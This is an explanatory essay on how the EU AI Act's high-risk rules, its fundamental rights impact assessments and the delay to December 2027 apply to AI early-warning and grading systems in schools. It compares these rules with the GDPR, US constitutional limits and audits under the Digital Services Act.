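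Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* sets out how the Act divides duties for high-risk systems between the company that provides the system and the school or authority that uses it. Providers must run a quality management system, keep technical documentation, put the system through a conformity assessment before selling it, register it and correct faults. Schools must follow the instructions, monitor how the system works and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. They must also tell students when the system makes or assists decisions about them, a notice that would have benefited Wisconsin's students.

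Schools must also assign human oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. This requires more than having a teacher look at the output, but it may still not be enough, because trained Greek teachers left much of the error in a plainly wrong mark uncorrected. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is short. A student flagged in eighth grade won't graduate for more than four years, and a school that kept logs only for the minimum period would have deleted the record of what staff saw by then.

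Public bodies, and private bodies providing public services, must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. The school describes how and how often it will use the system, which groups the system is likely to affect, how it could harm them, who will oversee it and what the school will do if things go wrong. The school then sends the assessment to the national regulator. This is the closest the Act comes to a socio-technical audit, since the assessment covers the school's own procedures. But it is a forecast, and the Act doesn't require schools to compare results between groups afterwards. Schools A and B could file the same assessment, and the regulator wouldn't learn that one followed up 70% of its flags and the other 30%. In similar cases, a school may rely on an assessment the provider has already done, although the provider can't know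 how busy the school's counsellors are.

Gill-Pedro (2025), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, argues that the assessment is a minimum, so national authorities may examine public bodies' use of AI more strictly. But countries can't add to the duties on AI providers, which are the same across the Union.

### The delay to December 2027

None of the high-risk duties applies to schools yet. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since July 2026, moved the start date for education and the other listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives late technical standards as one of the reasons. Companies that follow the official standards can presume that they comply, but the bodies writing them missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one, on quality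 management, by October 2026. The Commission also missed the Act's February 2026 deadline for explaining which systems are high-risk, and published only a draft in May.

Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and says they only give Brussels more time. Schools also have more time, which they could use to start recording who acts on an output and for which students. Without such records from before the duties begin, nobody will be able to tell whether the law changed anything.

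### Other rules already in force

Until then, students in the EU can rely mainly on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person. It could apply to software that automatically places students in courses, but it is much less likely to apply to an early warning score if a counsellor really decides what to do. It therefore gives little protection against unequal follow-up.

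American constitutional limits on using race left Wisconsin's scores open to challenge. Those limits wouldn't usually apply to a model that doesn't use race as an input, even if schools with mostly Black students had nobody to act on its flags.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to have outside auditors check their compliance, whereas a school writes its own rights assessment under the AI Act. Outside auditors don't guarantee a better result, though. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) warns that auditors may depend on the platforms for money, and that common audit methods treat a platform as if it never changed. A school vendor that paid for its own audit could create the same dependence, and a September audit might no longer describe the product after a January update.
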